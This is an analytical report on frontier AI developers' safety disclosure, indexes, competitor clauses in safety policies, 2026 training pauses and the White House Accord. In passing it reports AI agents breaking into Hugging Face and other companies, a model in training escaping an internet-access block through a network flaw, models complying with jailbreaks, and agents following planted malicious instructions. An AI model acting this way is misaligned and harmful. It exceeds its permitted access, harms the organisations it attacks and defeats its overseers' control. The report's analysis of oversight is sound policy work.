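Even the leading developers' incident reports are incomplete, so what the public knows depends partly on who noticed an incident and who asked about it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and did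 not name the victims. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Two indexes and a government test

For the safety index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One reviewer was Zeng Yi, the Beijing researcher who has warned that AI could cause human extinction. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

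| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Plans for existential safety |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

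The Institute campaigns on AI risk, and a developer can lose marks for disagreeing with it. However, this applies to only two of the 37 indicators, which record whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither explains why DeepSeek has no published framework.

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two averages, so a company's own choices seem to matter at least as much as its country.

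A developer that discloses more about its safety work is not necessarily safer. The reviewers put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it used many kinds of tests and several outside testers. A few weeks after they stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Conversely, a developer that publishes nothing may have done little harm because its models are weak. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use.

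*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly, including what companies reveal about their training data and environmental impact. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, and xAI scored 14 (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Some of the fall may have occurred because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

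A developer's willingness to disclose evidently depends on more than how advanced or careful it is. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They included OpenAI and Meta, but also IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are not at the frontier. Anthropic leads the safety index but did not write a report, so the researchers prepared one for it, as they did for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

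Governments can test a model without relying on its developer's account. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the most secure of these models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek has since replaced that model, and the center is part of a government that wants American AI to win. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so anyone who doubted the results could repeat the tests.

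### What safety work costs

Developers publish very little about how many people work on safety or how much they spend on it. OpenAI gave one useful figure in August 2026, when it said that new monitoring would need about 20 per cent more compute. The system checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

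If every 100 units of compute need 20 more for monitoring, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that doubling compute gains a laboratory 3.25 months, so giving up a sixth of it would delay the laboratory by less than one month. A leader could easily accept that delay, and so could many followers, at least if they monitored only their most capable models.

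Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work when it delayed its next model, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It is hard to judge how large a shift this is without knowing how many people already worked on safety or how long the reassigned staff will stay.

### What the competitor clauses permit

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

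The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations alone. Instead, it makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
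- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation Amodei fears from China. In that case Anthropic promises only to consider pausing, though its old policy would have required it to stop.

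Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to get faster. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. This doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because METR measured only well-specified tasks and the policy refers to capabilities in general.

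Even if Anthropic has crossed that threshold, the first promise would bind the company only if it had clear evidence of a significant lead. The leading American laboratories are so close together that such evidence would be hard to get.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the change writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That's a fair point, and the new text gives a more candid account of what Anthropic will do. But a company that has promised only to consider pausing can carry on without the public explanation it would have to give if it broke a promise to pause.

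OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows the company to lower its safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biological weapons must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

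The conditions limit a race to the bottom, but they let the least careful frontier developer set the minimum standard. Open models may make the clause easy to trigger, because a Chinese laboratory could release an open model with similar hacking ability and no lasting safeguards within months of OpenAI releasing its own model. OpenAI could then argue, with some justification, that relaxing its rules would add little danger.

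Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's protections are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If this leads the group to accept weaker protection, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. The group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision.

There is no public sign that either company has invoked its clause. In the July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its main clause and has not done so, which suggests it hasn't used the clause. Rivals may still have influenced its decisions.

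The Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this happened before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause. The Institute points out that this option depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, all stopping on the same verifiable terms, and that no company offered to go first.

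### The stops of 2026

Soon afterwards, several developers stopped some of their work anyway.

| When | Developer | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | About two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins at three organizations |
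| By September | Meta | The launch of Muse, for months | Safety and security concerns |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got round a block on internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | No particular incident |

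Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. IT之家 reported the length of OpenAI's September stop in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model had used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet on 20 September.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system that confines them. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says that such requirements slow its releases.

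Incidents prompted most of these stops. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its August decisions to the break-in and Astra's hacking ability. Its 11-day stop came directly after the September escape. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case, because OpenAI held it back after internal tests, before customers could use it.

The law explains less about the two training pauses, because California sued OpenAI only in November, after both. The prospect of lawsuits may still have made executives more careful, and OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra Critical two weeks later, apparently before finishing the rewrite.

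Reputation probably had more to do with Anthropic's November delay. Amodei said no specific incident caused it and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay, according to WPXI. Other news could have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic recruit, as its founders hoped.

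A comfortable lead can't fully explain why developers pause, since Meta delayed Muse while trying to catch up, but it may explain how long they are willing to stop. If a laboratory leads its nearest American rival by three months, an 11-day pause uses about an eighth of that lead, while a six-week delay uses nearly half. OpenAI's pauses were therefore minor compared with Anthropic's delay, even for a company with a small lead. OpenAI nevertheless says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

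These stops are evidence against the cruder claim that no company can pause during a race. They are weaker evidence against the race models, which predict that competing developers will take too few precautions rather than none. Most were short, and most followed a failure that the developer could hardly ignore.

Developers also kept building dangerous capabilities. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Finding such flaws helps defenders, and restricting the release is a precaution. But a Critical rating now seems to affect who can use an OpenAI model more than whether the company builds it.

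### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

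A company that ignored its auditor might therefore suffer embarrassment and Trump's displeasure, but the accord gives nobody the power to fine it or stop a training run. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, and no Chinese or European developer signed it. The audits may still produce useful information, since an auditor can find problems that a company has missed or does not want to discuss.

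As a first step, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it said would support its commitments under the accord. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be left out of the published reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

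### Whether being behind explains weak disclosure

The companies nearest the frontier publish the most about safety, but that doesn't prove that followers neglect safety because they are behind. Leaders also differ from followers in other ways, and nine companies are too few to separate the possible causes statistically.

Being behind probably has some effect, because a developer whose models can't yet help much with a dangerous task has less to test and report. This excuse gets weaker as the developer catches up. Being behind also doesn't explain the changes in rank since the winter index. Meta rose from sixth to fourth while it was still trying to catch up, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

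Company size explains Mistral's low score better than it explains xAI's or Alibaba's. A small developer may struggle to pay for elaborate tests of whether its model could help make a biological weapon. But it costs very little to publish a framework, name a person responsible for it, and give employees a way to report concerns. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

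Open release helps with some kinds of disclosure but makes some protections harder. Outsiders can examine DeepSeek's weights without permission, as the American government did, so the public may know more about how DeepSeek's models behave than the company's safety documents reveal. But the Institute's reviewers may give an open developer less credit for its safeguards, since the developer can't monitor people who run the model themselves. That doesn't excuse failing to publish tests before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

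Legal duties have visibly affected which risks OpenAI covers. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs in 2023, but the law makes it harder to abandon the practice.

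The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused, yet Meta's score in the safety index is four times Mistral's. One reason may be that much of the information goes to regulators rather than the public.

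The same is true in China, where companies must assess the security of a public generative AI service and file it with the internet regulator before launch. The regulator publishes the names of approved services but not the full test results. The Institute says that DeepSeek's, Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect these rules rather than the companies' own leadership. Its reviewers describe leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards existential risk. A low score may therefore understate how much Chinese regulators know about a model. But the filings mostly concern a service's output to users, so regulators may learn little about whether a model would try to escape its developer's control.

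### The shortage of independent safety money in China

China also has few independent organizations that could test models or criticize developers, which ChinaTalk attributes mainly to a lack of funding. American charities received $557 billion in donations in 2023, about 27 times as much as Chinese ones. But American billionaires are only about four times as rich as China's in total, so a shortage of wealth explains little of the difference in donations.

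Chinese law also makes AI safety work harder to fund. Charities must work under the Communist Party's leadership, and donors tend to choose established causes such as health and education. Since 2016, foreign non-profits have had to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits that once received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad now receive a similar share from domestic sources. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, but Beijing is unlikely to let much foreign money reach Chinese organizations.

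State-backed institutions therefore do most of the safety work. The Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also trains its own models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. China's counterpart to the British AISI is a network of people who work at other institutions, and it has no budget or staff of its own. These bodies do valuable research, but a young researcher with an unpopular idea has few places to pursue it before the state decides that the idea matters.

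This shortage weakens disclosure indirectly. In the United States, METR has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal evidence, and Transluce has linked attempted break-ins at government websites to OpenAI's agents. Chinese laboratories face much less of this scrutiny, so they have less reason to publish before outsiders do.

The laboratories can publish their own tests without charitable money, however, and some could now pay for outside ones. One per cent of DeepSeek's autumn funding round would be about $156 million, more than half of ChinaTalk's lower estimate for Western AI safety philanthropy. Researchers funded by DeepSeek would not be fully independent, but they could begin with the dangerous-capability tests for which the company received an F.
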